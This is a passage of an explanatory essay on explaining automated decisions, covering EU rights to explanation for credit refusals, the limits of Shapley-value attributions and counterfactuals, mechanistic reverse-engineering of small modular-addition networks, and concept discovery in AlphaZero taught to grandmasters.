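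Austrian law as a rule denied people access wherever it would compromise a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that EU law rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy, or whose explanation would expose other people's data, must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see. CK may therefore never see the list of other people's scores, but a judge who has it could check whether D&B was telling CK the truth.

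### A second right with an uncertain start

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds another right to explanation. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation makes based on output from certain high-risk AI systems. People who believe such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, points out that AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. The article is therefore meant for refusals like CK's.

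Article 86 is broader than the GDPR right in that it also covers decisions that are not purely automated. A bank would still owe an explanation if a clerk signed off a refusal based on the system's output. But Article 86 may also require less detail, since a bank could describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision without saying much about the procedure that produced the score.

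It is hard to say when the right begins. Under *Article 113*, the EU AI Act applies from 2 August 2026, with exceptions. A new exception comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the sections on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that those sections contain both the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties that follow. For systems of the kind Article 86 covers, the sections now apply from 2 December 2027.

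Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, and the Omnibus does not amend it. The right has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but it depends on a category whose defining rules do not apply for another year or more. A court could well decide that nobody can use the right before December 2027. Organisations must also tell people when they use such systems on them, a duty that Stanciu (2025) lists in conference slides on Article 86, but this duty is among the postponed rules. Until it applies, some people who might want an explanation won't know that such a system was used.

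If a high-risk system is on the market before the rules start to apply, the Act covers its operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private lender that keeps using an unchanged model from early 2027 may therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. The GDPR right has no such exemption and is, for now, the safer one for a refused applicant to invoke.

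### Dividing a refusal into shares

Neither law prescribes a technique. For a learned model whose workings nobody can read, a company will usually calculate a post-hoc explanation. One common type is feature attribution, which gives each factor a share of the result, much like the list of factors for and against that IBM's cloud service displayed. ("Feature" here means an input, such as income, and not a pattern of activations inside a network.)

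The best-known attributions are Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint enterprise among partners who contribute unequally. When a company applies them to a model, the factors take the place of the partners. What they divide is the difference between the applicant's result and that of a reference applicant. The share of factor i is

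φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The number of factors is n, and the sum runs over every group S of factors that leaves out i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of factors in the group, and v(S) is the model's output for an invented person who has the real applicant's values on the factors in S and the reference applicant's values on all the others. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when factor i also switches to the applicant's value. The first bracket is the proportion of all switching orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. So φᵢ is the average effect of switching factor i over all these orders. With 20 factors, each share requires 2¹⁹ = 524,288 comparisons, and software normally estimates the sum from a sample.

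Shapley proved that only his division satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. For instance, the shares must add up to the total, and a partner who never makes a difference must get nothing. The proof makes the method attractive to a company that has to justify its choice of explanation.

Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 (approval) if monthly income is at least €2,000 and debts are no more than €5,000, and 0 (refusal) otherwise. The applicant earns €1,700 and owes €8,000. The reference applicant earns €2,500 and owes €1,000, and is approved. If we first change the reference applicant's income to the applicant's, the output drops from 1 to 0, and changing the debts afterwards has no effect. If we change the debts first, they cause the whole drop and the income has no effect. Each factor has an effect of −1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average, −½.

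A letter based on these values would state that the applicant's income and debts each accounted for half of the refusal. She might sensibly decide to reduce her debts first. But if she paid off €3,000 and still earned €1,700, the model would reject her again. It would also reject her if she raised her income and left her debts unchanged.

The arithmetic is correct. But the calculation starts from a successful applicant and measures the effect of making his file worse, whereas she starts from a refusal and wants to know what would reverse it. The values also depend on which applicant is used as the reference. If he had earned €2,500 but owed €8,000, the model would have refused him too, leaving no difference to divide, and both of her factors would have received a value of zero.

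Now suppose a second, more lenient lender approves anyone who passes on income or on debts. If we start from the original reference applicant, the first switch leaves the approval in place and the second turns it into a refusal. Averaged over the two possible orders, each factor again gets −½.

| Applicant's file | Strict lender (must pass both) | Lenient lender (must pass either) |
|---|---|---|
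| Unchanged | Refused | Refused |
| Income corrected | Refused | Approved |
| Debts corrected | Refused | Approved |
| Both corrected | Approved | Approved |
| Shapley values for income and debts | −½ and −½ | −½ and −½ |

An applicant who receives these values can't tell which kind of lender she is dealing with, although she should act differently with each.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved that the problem is general. Its main result covers every attribution method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output for the reference cases. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each factor gets the attribution it would have got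 on its own. Shapley values have both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular alternative that moves in a straight line from the reference to the applicant and adds up each factor's effect along the way.

The theorem concerns a user who has only the attributions and wants to know which of two claims about the model is true near a particular applicant, such as "a higher value here raises the score" or "a higher value here lowers it". If the class of models is varied enough, no method of interpreting the attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

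A model with a single factor shows why. Suppose a lender scores people only on how long they have lived at their current address. The applicant has lived at hers for two years and scores 0.4, while the reference applicant has ten years and scores 0.7. Completeness fixes the attribution at 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, whatever the model does between those points. The score might climb steadily from the second year to the tenth in one model, and fall until the fourth year before climbing in another. If the applicant waits a year before reapplying, she improves her chances with the first model and worsens them with the second, but her attribution is −0.3 in both. If the two scores were equal, the attribution would be zero, even if the score was changing steeply at two years. Linearity extends the problem to models that add up many factors.

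The proof applies only to classes of models flexible enough to bend in this way between the applicant and the reference. These include neural networks of reasonable size, even those with units like the mail filter's. Linear models, such as Watson's weighted sum of evidence, can't bend this way, and most attribution methods give correct answers for them.

People do make the inferences that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. The conclusion may be correct, but the values alone could not establish it.

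The theorem is about the worst case, so attribution methods may still work for most of the models lenders use. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found that the methods can fail on average, both in theory, for a family of polynomial models, and in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. Measuring how the output responds to a tiny change in each factor was often more reliable. For the strict lender, however, a tiny change in income or debts has no effect, so an applicant relying on this method could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

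In a comparison with Bilodeau's result, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) says it proves that attributions to single factors fail even for very simple models, with only one group of correlated factors. It proposes attributing results to groups of factors instead. In the example, income and debts together would then get the whole −1. This would help the strict lender's applicant, who would no longer think she could fix half the problem, but not the lenient lender's applicant, who needs to know that one correction is enough.

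### What would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation, the other common type of post-hoc explanation, tells a person what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. If x is the applicant's file and f is the model, the company looks for the file x′ closest to x for which f(x′) is an approval. The strict lender's applicant would learn that she needed both €300 more a month and €3,000 less debt, while the lenient lender's applicant would learn that either change would have been enough. Unlike the Shapley values, these explanations reflect the difference between the two lenders.

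A company can find a counterfactual without understanding its model, by running altered files through it until one is approved. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining exactly what the user needs to know and then querying the model many times. They argue that this simple approach can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. The CJEU suggested something similar for credit profiles. If a company gave CK only Shapley values, she could not, in general, work out from them how different data would have changed the result.

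Counterfactuals, however, leave the company a good deal of discretion. There are usually several ways to turn a refusal into an approval, and somebody has to decide whether €300 of monthly income is a smaller change than €3,000 of debt. Suppose the model also uses the applicant's address, which was on the Vienna expert's list. The lender could truthfully tell her that €300 more a month would have got her the loan, without mentioning that a different postcode would have too. The advice about income is more useful if she wants to reapply, but she would be better served by knowing about the postcode if she wants to complain.

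She also has to trust that the company ran the right model. CK received information that contradicted the decision it was supposed to explain, and a counterfactual calculated with the wrong scoring rule would have been no better. Only someone with access to the model, such as a court or an authority, can rerun it to check.

### Grounds to contest a decision

The applicant learns nothing from this about how the model works internally. The usual defence is that she needs only grounds to contest the decision. The CJEU's reasoning supports this defence, since the judges used the right to contest to infer what an explanation must contain.

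The defence is sound when the mistake is in one person's file. If a lender has recorded the wrong income for an applicant, she can prove the entry wrong without knowing anything about the scoring rule. The defence is weaker when the file is correct and the rule is at fault, because a truthful counterfactual about her income may give her no hint of the fault. Some researchers would therefore replace opaque models in decisions like these. As long as lenders use such models, a court or authority that can run many altered files through the model is much more likely to find a faulty rule than an applicant with one letter about one refusal.

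## Small networks whose learned algorithm has been recovered

Researchers have found out how a handful of very small networks work internally by reasoning backwards from the weights. A court could not learn this about a lender's model just by rerunning it. In the best-known case, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analyzed a network that had learned to add.

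The addition was modular, which means that numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Six hours after eight o'clock it is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. The network added modulo 113. Its inputs and answers were whole numbers from 0 to 112, and whenever a sum reached 113, the right answer was the sum minus 113. The network was trained only on examples, without being given this rule, and it received the numbers as 113 separate labels with no information about their order or size.

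The network is a tiny transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It turns each label into a list of 128 learned values, called an embedding. An attention step then combines the two numbers' embeddings, and a layer of 512 hidden units processes the result. The network gives each of the 113 possible answers a score and outputs the answer with the highest one.

### Success that came late

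Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, so it had apparently just memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100 percent. Power and colleagues first reported this sudden late success, called "grokking", in 2022.

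A network can't memorise pairs that weren't in its training data, so by then its weights had to contain a general method of adding. Nanda and colleagues set out to find that method.

### Numbers stored as waves

They looked at how the embedding values change as the number goes from 0 to 112. A Fourier transform splits such a sequence into regular waves of different frequencies. A sequence of 113 values has 56 possible frequencies, and an arbitrary sequence would contain all of them. The trained network's embeddings contained only six to any significant degree, and the later parts of the network used five, which complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles over the 113 numbers.

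Waves suit this task because a cosine and a sine of the same frequency together place each number at a point on a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and sums wrap around automatically because a full turn returns to the same point. For addition modulo 7, with a wave that completes one cycle over the seven numbers, each step is 360° / 7, or about 51.4°. The number 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their sum is 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. This matches 5 + 4 = 9, which is 2 modulo 7.

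The network stores cosines and sines instead of angles, but a standard identity is enough to combine them:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

For 5 and 4 this gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, the cosine of 102.9°. A similar identity compares the result with each possible answer c. If p is the modulus (here 7, in the real network 113), the score of c is

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where the sum runs over the few frequencies k that the network uses. In the trained network each term also has its own weight. When c is the right answer, every cosine is 1. The table shows the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7 with three frequencies.

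| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.62. Modulo 113, the neighbours would score 0.998, so a single low-frequency wave would barely distinguish them from the right answer. If the network's five frequencies had equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2. Some other wrong answers would score higher than −2, but the average over all wrong answers would be just below zero.

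### What the interventions confirmed

Finding waves in the weights suggests that the network runs this algorithm but doesn't prove it. Nanda and colleagues therefore fitted the formula to the scores the network gave, and it accounted for 95 percent of their variation. They then intervened on the network and judged the effect by the loss, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce.

Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 percent, so the deleted part was mostly noise. The researchers also found formulas for 433 of the 512 hidden units, each made of sines and cosines at a single frequency. Replacing those units with the formulas raised the loss by 3 percent and left accuracy unchanged. Finally, they blocked the ten channels (a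 cosine and a sine for each frequency) through which the hidden units were thought to pass on their results. The loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

The last result is hard to explain if the network was doing something else. Nanda and colleagues also explained the sudden success by measuring, at intervals during training, how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how badly it did without them. From about pass 1,400, its performance on the training pairs depended increasingly on those frequencies, although it still did no better on unseen pairs. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised part faded and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The mechanism had therefore been developing for thousands of passes before the test results improved. The training procedure kept shrinking all the weights slightly,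 which favours a compact general method over thousands of memorised answers. Without this or some similar pressure, grokking did not occur.

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of algorithm in a different type of network. Changing the network's weights likewise showed that its accuracy depends on the frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. That was somewhat too strong, since 79 hidden units did not fit their formulas well and nobody yet knew how the layer of hidden units did its part. They were frank about the cost. The analysis took a lot of manual work on one small network with one simple task. (Researchers have since traced how a large language model adds two numbers, though far less completely.)

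### The clock and the pizza

The identity above requires the network to multiply one number's cosine by the other's. Attention can do this, but hidden units that add up their inputs and replace negative totals with zero can't do it directly. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and held the attention constant in some of them so that it couldn't multiply. Those with constant attention also learned the task perfectly, using a method the paper calls the "pizza" algorithm. It calls the method found by Nanda and colleagues the "clock".

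A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then it takes the midpoint between the two being added. In addition modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 give 2. The midpoint between 5 and 4 is 0.90 of the way from the centre to the rim, and the midpoint between 6 and 3 is on the same line through the centre, but only 0.22 of the way out. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one such line. The network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or equivalently, which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. This requires absolute values, which hidden units can compute easily.

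The pizza score is the clock score with an extra factor for each frequency:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The score of the right answer should depend on how far apart a and b are in a pizza network, but not in a clock network. With k = 1, the right answer in a pizza network would score 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in the network with fixed attention. When they isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75 percent.

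If two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is so close to the centre that the network can hardly determine which line it is on. The trained network compensated by using several circles at once, each of which fails on different pairs. It got 32.8 percent of sums right with only one circle left and 91.4 percent with three.

The two kinds of network compute the same answers in different ways. Zhong and colleagues could shift training from one kind to the other by changing the strength of the attention or the width of the network, and some networks appeared to mix the two methods. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks that had mastered the task stored the numbers on clean circles, and the share was between 6 and 12 percent for networks with two to four layers. The cut-off for a clean circle was strict, but Zhong and colleagues left the other networks for later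 study, so most of the networks they trained remained unexplained.

### One algorithm after all?

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the differences were superficial, because clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem allows a number to be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder leaves a group of candidates, and only 10 belongs to both groups.

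A hidden unit whose frequency divides the modulus can respond to exactly such a group. The moduli 59 and 113 are prime and have no suitable divisors, but McCracken and colleagues show that a unit following a single wave still responds to an approximate group. The members of this group lie close together once the numbers are reordered to suit the wave's frequency. The correct answer is the number consistent with all the groups.

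They also prove how many frequencies are enough. With m frequencies drawn at random, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with a probability of at least ρ, if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies suffice for an even chance. If the modulus were ten thousand times larger, twelve would do. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow in this slow, logarithmic way.

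McCracken and colleagues present their description as a template that clocks and pizzas implement differently. The template does more than leave out the differences between them, because it led the researchers to predict correctly that networks adding modulo 66, a composite number, would favour frequencies that give exact groups. They replaced hidden units with fitted waves across many sizes and settings, often without loss of accuracy, although the deeper layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. They say they don't know why some networks learn a few frequencies while the simplest ones learn every possible frequency.

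Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and say that the clock doesn't arise in practice. They took a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, and examined all the hidden units of one frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to those units formed the same flat disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The units in both also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, a pattern previously used to identify pizza networks. Statistics from 703 trained networks supported the same conclusion.

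This evidence comes from largely the same team as the abstract algorithm and mainly concerns the first layer of hidden units. Zhong and colleagues had distinguished the two kinds by measuring the final scores, so some difference may well remain there. Everyone in this dispute accepts the waves, and that the scores peak at the right answer because cosines line up there, but they disagree about the step in the middle. Researchers could still disagree about this after nearly three years, even though the network is small and every weight is open to inspection, which suggests how difficult it is to recover a learned algorithm.

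### From an explanation to a proof

Anyone can prove that the addition network is accurate by running all 12,769 pairs through it, without understanding how it works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) grades explanations by whether they make such proofs shorter, because someone who understands a network should be able to prove how well it performs with less work than exhaustive testing takes.

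The owner of the toy mail filter from the first section, with y = 2h₁ − 3h₂ − 1, might claim that it never moves a message from a known sender to the spam folder. She could prove this by checking all four such messages, or by reasoning from the formula. A known sender always makes h₂ equal to 2, which contributes −6, while h₁ is never more than 2 and so contributes at most 4. The score is then at most 4 − 6 − 1 = −3, so the message always reaches the inbox. With a thousand yes-or-no inputs, there would be far too many messages to check, but the argument from the formula would be as short as before.

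*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general procedure. The researcher turns the explanation into a program that reads the weights and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A good explanation gives a minimum close to the true accuracy and needs little computation. Because the program works with the real weights, a wrong explanation can only weaken the guarantee, not make it false.

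*Compact Proofs* tried this on small networks that pick the largest of several numbers. Better understanding led to shorter proofs, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was that a proof must assume the worst case wherever an explanation is only approximate, and many small errors add up until the guarantee is of little use. These networks also had no layer of hidden units like the one that performs much of the computation in the addition network.

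Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, took on that layer. Earlier researchers knew which waves went into it and which came out, but had established this for pizza networks by trying every input. According to Yip and colleagues, the layer estimates the area under a curve. Each hidden unit has its own offset φ, and the offsets are spread almost evenly around the circle. The unit's output weights are shifted by twice that offset. Each unit therefore supplies one thin rectangle, and the sum of all the rectangles approximates an integral. With w = 2πk/p, its value is

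∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

taken once around the circle, from −π to π. The right-hand side is the wave that the scores are made of. With this account Yip and colleagues could put a limit on the layer's error without running every pair, in a time that grows only in proportion to the number of weights. They found the same pattern in another 150 networks.

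Proofs can also reveal flaws in an explanation that has passed other tests. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the wave algorithm from modular addition to other operations with a similar structure, such as applying one reordering of a list after another. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues then found a different mechanism in networks trained under identical conditions. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) concluded that both explanations missed much of the structure. Its own explanation, which combines them, yielded useful guarantees for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proof failed turned out not to work as the explanation claimed. None of the commercial explanations described so far came with a test like this, which could show a customer where an explanation is wrong.

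### Thousands of explanations that pass

Even so, a guarantee shows only that an explanation is good enough to predict performance, and other explanations might do as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that the usual tests almost never single out one explanation.

Nobody can list every possible explanation of the addition network, so the researchers used networks small enough for a complete list. Their main example has two inputs, two layers of three hidden units and one output. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. A network could do this in more than one way. It might check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it might check for the first without the second, then for the second without the first, and accept either. Both methods give the same answers but different intermediate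 results, so one would expect examining the network to show which method it uses.

Researchers usually look for explanations in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. One is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. The team tested every possible circuit by removing all units and connections outside it and checking whether the remainder still gave the right answers, and 85 circuits passed. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that agreed with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, more than 45,000 in total.

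Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for where the network carries it out. They test a proposed location by intervening on the network. They run it on one input and record the activations that supposedly hold an intermediate result. They then run it on another input, replace the new activations with the recorded ones, and check that the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap. Méloux and colleagues required this to work for every combination of inputs. They tried only two algorithms on this network. Both passed perfectly, and together they could be placed in the network in 159 different ways.

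As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one reading, and fewer than 2 percent had just one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, though not significantly beyond four gates. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

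Some of this abundance comes from how Méloux and colleagues counted. For one circuit in a second exclusive-or network, the paper lists all 24 readings. In half of them, one hidden unit is a NAND gate (1 unless both inputs are 1), and in the other half it is a NOR gate (1 only if both are 0). Both fit because the unit's activation evidently depends on how many inputs are 1, which gives it three levels, and the reading changes with the cutoff between "0" and "1". They allowed only yes-or-no readings, but "counts the ones" would have replaced both and been more informative. The tests also ruled out most formulas, since only four of the 56 possible ones passed in that network. But this doesn't account for the 85 circuits, or for the two algorithms that both scored perfectly.

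### Larger models and stricter tests

Exclusive or has only four possible inputs, so there are very few cases on which rival explanations can differ. Méloux and colleagues concede that large language models may be different, but they think it is up to others to show why the problem should disappear. Later studies of language models have not shown that it does.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched for circuits in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion weights. Different inputs for the same task led to circuits made of different parts, but the circuits were interchangeable in what they computed. This suggests that a researcher may correctly describe what a circuit does even if it is not the only circuit for the task. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst has to make and could defend either way, and found that the resulting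 circuits were not interchangeable. It raises the concern that a regulator who receives such an explanation from a company would see one circuit without knowing how many others the same methods might have produced. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

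One response, proposed in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), is to also require that a circuit stay the same across inputs for one task and differ between unrelated tasks. Circuits built from large components were stable across inputs but largely the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits built from single neurons were specific to their task but changed from one input to the next.

Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem either, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows with a simple case. Two hidden units each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. As with the duplicate units in the mail filter, removing either one changes nothing, so there are two smallest circuits and no reason to prefer either. But setting one unit to 1 while keeping the input at 0 makes the output 1, which an explanation that omits that unit would not predict.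 The same test can be applied to either unit, so only an explanation that includes both passes. Interventions won't always be enough to choose between explanations, since the two algorithms for exclusive or both passed interventions on their intermediate results. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also have to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

### Must an explanation be unique?

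A network can have more than one correct explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail, and that any circuit is trivially a correct description of itself. "It adds angles" and a printout of every weight may both be true of the addition network without conflicting, though most people would want the first. Méloux and colleagues were looking for conflicting explanations with the same purpose and level of detail.

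Even then, they say, if an explanation correctly predicts what a network will do and how it will respond to changes, it may not matter in practice that another explanation does so too. Similarly, in physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics assume different underlying quantities but predict the same motions.

That is a good answer for an engineer who wants to change a network's behaviour and can check whether the change worked, but it is not much use to the credit applicant in Vienna, who has a right to know the procedure "actually applied" to her. If two incompatible accounts of the procedure pass every test, a company can give her the more flattering one and cite the tests as support. Her case also differs from the physicists', whose two formulations are provably equivalent, and from that of the exclusive-or network, whose rival accounts agree on all four inputs.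 Nobody can try every possible credit file, so two accounts of a lender's model may agree on all the files anyone has tested and disagree about hers. Running the model on a file where they disagree would rule out at least one account, but somebody first has to look for a second one.

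## Chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

Researchers could recognise the waves and remainders they found in the addition networks because both were familiar mathematics. But a system that outplays every human expert may rely on ideas that are not in any textbook. AlphaZero, a chess program made by DeepMind, is a good place to look for them because it learned entirely by playing against itself, without human games.

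AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of how the game will end. The search program then explores sequences of moves, using the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and selects a move. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its probabilities better match the moves the search favored and its estimates are closer to the results of the games.

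### Reading human concepts from the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, started with concepts that chess players already had. They mainly used probes, which are simple formulas trained to predict a concept from the network's activations. For example, a probe can convert a weighted sum of one layer's activations into a yes or no answer to whether the player to move still has both bishops. The researchers trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others, without changing AlphaZero's weights. They did this for well over a hundred concepts, at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

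The probes could read many of the concepts accurately from the trained network. They mostly did badly on the raw board position and on an untrained network, so training had made the information easier to extract. In many cases accuracy stayed low for the first 32,000 of a million training steps and then rose quickly. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position using only the difference between the two sides in the number of each type of piece. After 128,000 steps, the best weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn.

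A successful probe shows that a simple formula can extract the information from the network, but the network may not use it. Stockfish, a conventional chess program, computes a score called "imbalance" from the mix of pieces on each side. Probes could read this score from AlphaZero's early layers, yet it contributed almost nothing to predicting AlphaZero's evaluation and had disappeared by the end of the network's main part. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that such concept methods show correlation, not causation.

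A probe can also find only concepts that someone has defined in advance. Accuracy typically levelled off about halfway through the network, and sometimes fell after that. McGrath and colleagues concluded that their concepts covered only the earlier layers. When they split the later layers' activations into components automatically, they could not explain most of the components. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. That network's early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy in its deeper layers was only 50 to 65 percent. The paper calls the deeper representations "alien", although low accuracy can also mean that a concept is present in a form the test can't detect.

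### Finding a direction without a name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have. Because these concepts had no names, the researchers could not label examples for a probe, so they drew the examples from AlphaZero's search.

The researchers took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of it preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, which means the stronger should score about 61 percent against the weaker. The difference in their choices came from something AlphaZero had learned late in its training, which was therefore more likely to be advanced. For each position, the researchers recorded the line of play that the search chose and some lines that it explored but rated worse. They then ran the positions along each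 line through the network and stored the activations.

A concept, in their method, is a list of weights v, one for each activation in a layer. The weighted sum of the activations is a score for how strongly the concept is present. Geometrically, v is a direction in the space of all possible activations, and the score measures how far a position lies along it. If z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of a poor line, the computer looks for the v that makes

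|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

as small as possible while satisfying, for every t,

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Keeping the sum small forces most of the weights to zero, so v contains little that is irrelevant. A list of all zeros would also meet the condition as written, so a useful solution needs a minimum gap between the two sides. Suppose the gap is 1, the layer has only three activations and the lines are two moves long.

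| | Chosen line | Poor line |
|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | 3, 5, 2 | 2, 5, 1 |
| After move 2 | 4, 1, 6 | 3, 2, 6 |

The third activation separates the lines only after the first move, and the second activation separates them only after the second move. Only the first activation is higher in the chosen line both times, so the solution is v = (1, 0, 0). The real layers have 16,384 activations each. The researchers also compared the chosen line with several poor ones that branched off at different points, so that v would be less likely to reflect a chance feature of one line or a mixture of concepts. For plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

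This calculation produces a candidate v for almost any position. Many candidates are useless in other positions or represent something every club player knows, so most of the work went into discarding them.

### Teaching a weaker network first

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each candidate, Schut and colleagues collected further positions, which they called prototypes, where the same v separated the chosen line from a poor one at every move. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

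This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. For the paper's example concepts, students learned much faster from prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set, a student played the test positions as well as AlphaZero did after another 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. But students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so the prototypes may have been good teaching material in general, as well as examples of one particular idea.

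The other filter was for novelty. The researchers fed the network positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions in which its activations varied for each set. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector v more accurately with directions from AlphaZero's games than with the same number from grandmasters' games, however many they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, and fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates passed both filters.

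"Novel" has a narrow meaning here, because the test compares two collections of games as AlphaZero's network represents them. An idea may seldom appear in grandmasters' games because their opponents prevent it, even though the grandmasters know it well.

### Four players and 13 concepts

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. In the first phase, each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, the players saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

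| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
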